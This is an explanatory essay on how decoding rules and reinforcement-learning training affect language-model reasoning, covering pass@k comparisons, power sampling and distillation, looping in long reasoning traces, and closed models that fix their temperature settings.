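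The reasoning-trained model wrote "Wait", the most recognisable sign of such training, almost six times per response. But forcing the base model to write it after a formula, whether or not anything needed checking, halved its accuracy. In successful hybrid responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16, three-quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording. The benefit therefore depends on where the model stops to check, and on many choices that don't look like checking.

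### New ability or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more likely to write solutions it could already have written. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

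pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to reason, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version. They conclude that the training makes correct traces more likely without adding new ones, and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They found that learning from a stronger model's traces can instead widen that range.

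A crossover doesn't by itself show that the trained model has lost an ability. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training changes this to 90% for one and 0.1% for the other. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the average is almost 100% for the base model and 56% for the trained model. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but it would need thousands of attempts to do so reliably.

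A model given more attempts is also more likely to guess a right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces for GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one correct trace. The trained model had also solved 25, with at least one correct trace for 23. This is good evidence that the base model's rare successes on these problems weren't mostly luck, although GSM8K is an easy test.

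A reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counts an attempt as correct only if both the trace and the answer are correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. This is closer to a test of sound reasoning than ordinary pass@k, but it relies on an automatic verifier. With 1,024 attempts per problem, even a verifier that rarely accepts a bad trace has many chances to do so.

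Other replies concern the training itself. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the ProRL study, which argues that longer training reaches problems the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims gains beyond the base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a partial consensus that training mostly sharpens what a model already does well but may unlock new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

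The hybrid decoder complicates Yue and colleagues' reading. The table gives pass@k on the 120 AIME problems for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Attempts (k) | 4B base | 4B trained | 4B hybrid | 8B base | 8B trained | 8B hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% | 38.6% | 50.1% | 51.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

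The trained models lose their lead by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the hybrid keeps most of the gain at one attempt and solves more problems at 256. The trained model's choices are therefore useful even where its own coverage is no better, probably because the hybrid's responses stay more varied. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the hybrid's lead at 256 attempts is statistically significant over the trained model but not quite significant over the base model.

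Sharpening can also raise pass@k without information about which answers are correct. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to match the power distribution at α = 1.5, it solved more MATH500 problems at large k than it had before training, but higher powers lowered pass@k.

For example, a model might give one correct text a probability of 0.1% and each of 9,990 wrong texts a probability of 0.01%. At α = 1.5, the correct text's probability rises to about 0.32%, because it was ten times as probable as any single wrong one. The chance of finding it in 100 attempts rises from 10% to 27%. A rise in pass@k after training therefore doesn't prove that the model has gained a new ability, because a rare trace may just have become common enough to appear.

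### What a success or a failure proves

If a model answers wrongly under one decoding rule but correctly under another that uses only the model's own probabilities, the network already had what it needed to produce the correct trace, since only the decoding changed. Karan and Du's power sampling supports this conclusion about base models, because it raised their scores without further training.

What a correct answer shows about a model's ability depends on how often the model produces one and who picks it out. The softmax gives every token some probability, so any text is possible in principle. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would spell out a correct solution. A model that answers correctly in most single attempts has an ability that a user can rely on, whereas one right answer in 1,024, found by checking the answer key, shows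 only that the model can sometimes write it.

The hybrid decoder's 18.4% doesn't show that the base model could have reached that score on its own, because a trained model chose 4% of the tokens. The 13.2% score with "Alright" is better evidence of a hidden ability, since one fixed word contains no information about any particular problem.

A failure proves much less, because one wrong greedy trace shows only that that path fails. If 16 sampled attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, that limit falls to about 0.3%. These limits apply only to the decoding rule that produced the samples, and a different temperature, opening word or search method could have a higher success rate.

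### Training a search into one ordinary generation

Power sampling has to repeat its search for every question. *Sharpen Without Search* pays that cost once, through a method it calls on-policy power distillation. For each training question:

1. The model being trained writes 16 candidate responses in blocks of 64 tokens.
2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each block, and a program drops or copies candidates as in Power-SMC.
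3. Training makes the finished responses more probable, in proportion to weights computed from the original model's probabilities.

The method needs no correct answers. Afterwards, the model generates a single response in the ordinary way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ordinary distillation teaches the model to imitate the original at a low temperature, one token at a time.

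| Model | MATH500, τ = 1 | MATH500, τ = 0.25 | GSM8K, τ = 1 | GSM8K, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.25 | 70.13 | 59.25 | 76.13 |
| Ordinary distillation | 62.25 | 68.25 | 74.88 | 74.38 |
| Power distillation | 73.25 | 78.50 | 86.50 | 91.13 |

Power distillation's largest gain on MATH500 is 23.0 points, with both models at a temperature of 1. But lowering the original model's temperature gains 19.9 of those points without any training. With both models at 0.25, power distillation adds 8.4 points, which is the better estimate of what the search contributed. In a separate comparison on 250 problems, the trained model scored 78.4% with a single response, almost as high as the original model with a 16-candidate search (79.2%).

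When Talwar and colleagues tried to train a base model towards the power distribution, it ended up giving very short answers. Power distillation guards against this by continuing to lower the weight of a finished candidate at the average rate of the unfinished ones, so stopping early brings no advantage. It also falls well short of its target power. In a test with a smaller model, training towards a power of 4 had the effect of a power of about 2. This shortfall may help explain why the share of MATH500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.0% to 88.5% instead of falling.

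Power distillation also added 4.4 points on MATH500 to DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, the model that a lower temperature didn't help. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.9 to 7.9 points, but the result suggests that sharpening whole texts can still improve a model after reinforcement learning.

### Why long traces loop

Loops are the clearest case where the decoding rule still matters for a reasoning-trained model. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, which generated its training traces, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B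 looped far more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Raising the temperature made loops much rarer in all the models.

Since a perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop no more than QwQ-32B does, Pipis and colleagues attribute the smaller models' extra looping to errors in what they learned. They explain one kind of loop with a calculation. Suppose that at some point in the training traces, the writer takes a useful step with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that had learned this perfectly would always take the useful step under greedy decoding. But if a model hasn't learned to distinguish the useful step from four others, it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five. Each gets 0.14, so going back, at 0.3, becomes the most probable choice. Greedy decoding then goes back every time it reaches that point, while ordinary sampling would go back ten times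 in a row only about six times in a million.

Pipis and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a small network to find its way through a branching graph. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal 5% of the time, worse than the 20% it would get by picking a branch at random. When the training traces also included some wrong turns, accuracy at a temperature of 1 rose to 72%, but the routes were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. They therefore call temperature a stopgap that gets the model out of the loop without teaching it which step to take.

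Loops can arise even when no step is hard to learn. If five branches are equally good, small errors make one slightly more probable than the others, and it tends to stay that way on later visits. A greedy decoder then keeps choosing that branch even after it has failed. Similarly, when OpenThinker3-1.5B tried to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22, it repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. In the graph task, training on traces that favoured untried branches removed the loops completely.

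Some loops consist of true statements. In another trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating a correct fact about how the problem forms its two-letter words. Each repetition is locally sound, but the trace never establishes an answer, so the response is globally insufficient.

Later studies find loops that a search for repeated text would miss. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) reports that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces ran to at least 16,000 tokens on 46 problems (9.2%) with greedy decoding and 16 (3.2%) with sampling. In these long outputs, it mostly re-checked its work in new words. Only eight problems appear in both groups, so sampling also ran long on eight problems that greedy decoding had finished. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that loops of repeated statements are much more common in reasoning-trained models than in base or instruction-tuned ones,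 and usually follow a burst of reflective sentences. According to *LoopGuard* (2026), variety drops suddenly when a loop begins and then stays low, and this happens sooner in smaller models. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes the same problem in Qwen3.5-4B, a newer small model.

Pipis and colleagues say that most developers of open-weight reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops. They cite the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

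### Who sets the temperature

Users of many closed models no longer have this choice. In April 2026, a developer reported in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, confirms that Anthropic removed these settings from Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them.

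OpenAI's documentation page *Create chat completion* says that support for settings such as temperature varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes the error message "Only the default (1) value is supported." Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as an exception that accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also fixes the temperature of its Kimi K2.6 model.

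The remaining setting is usually reasoning effort, which influences how much the model writes before it answers. Opus 4.7 has five levels, from low to max, and Raschka counts five or six for each size of GPT-5.6. Users can request a longer search within the trace but can't change how the decoder picks each token. Researchers comparing decoding rules on the same network therefore mostly have to use open-weight models.
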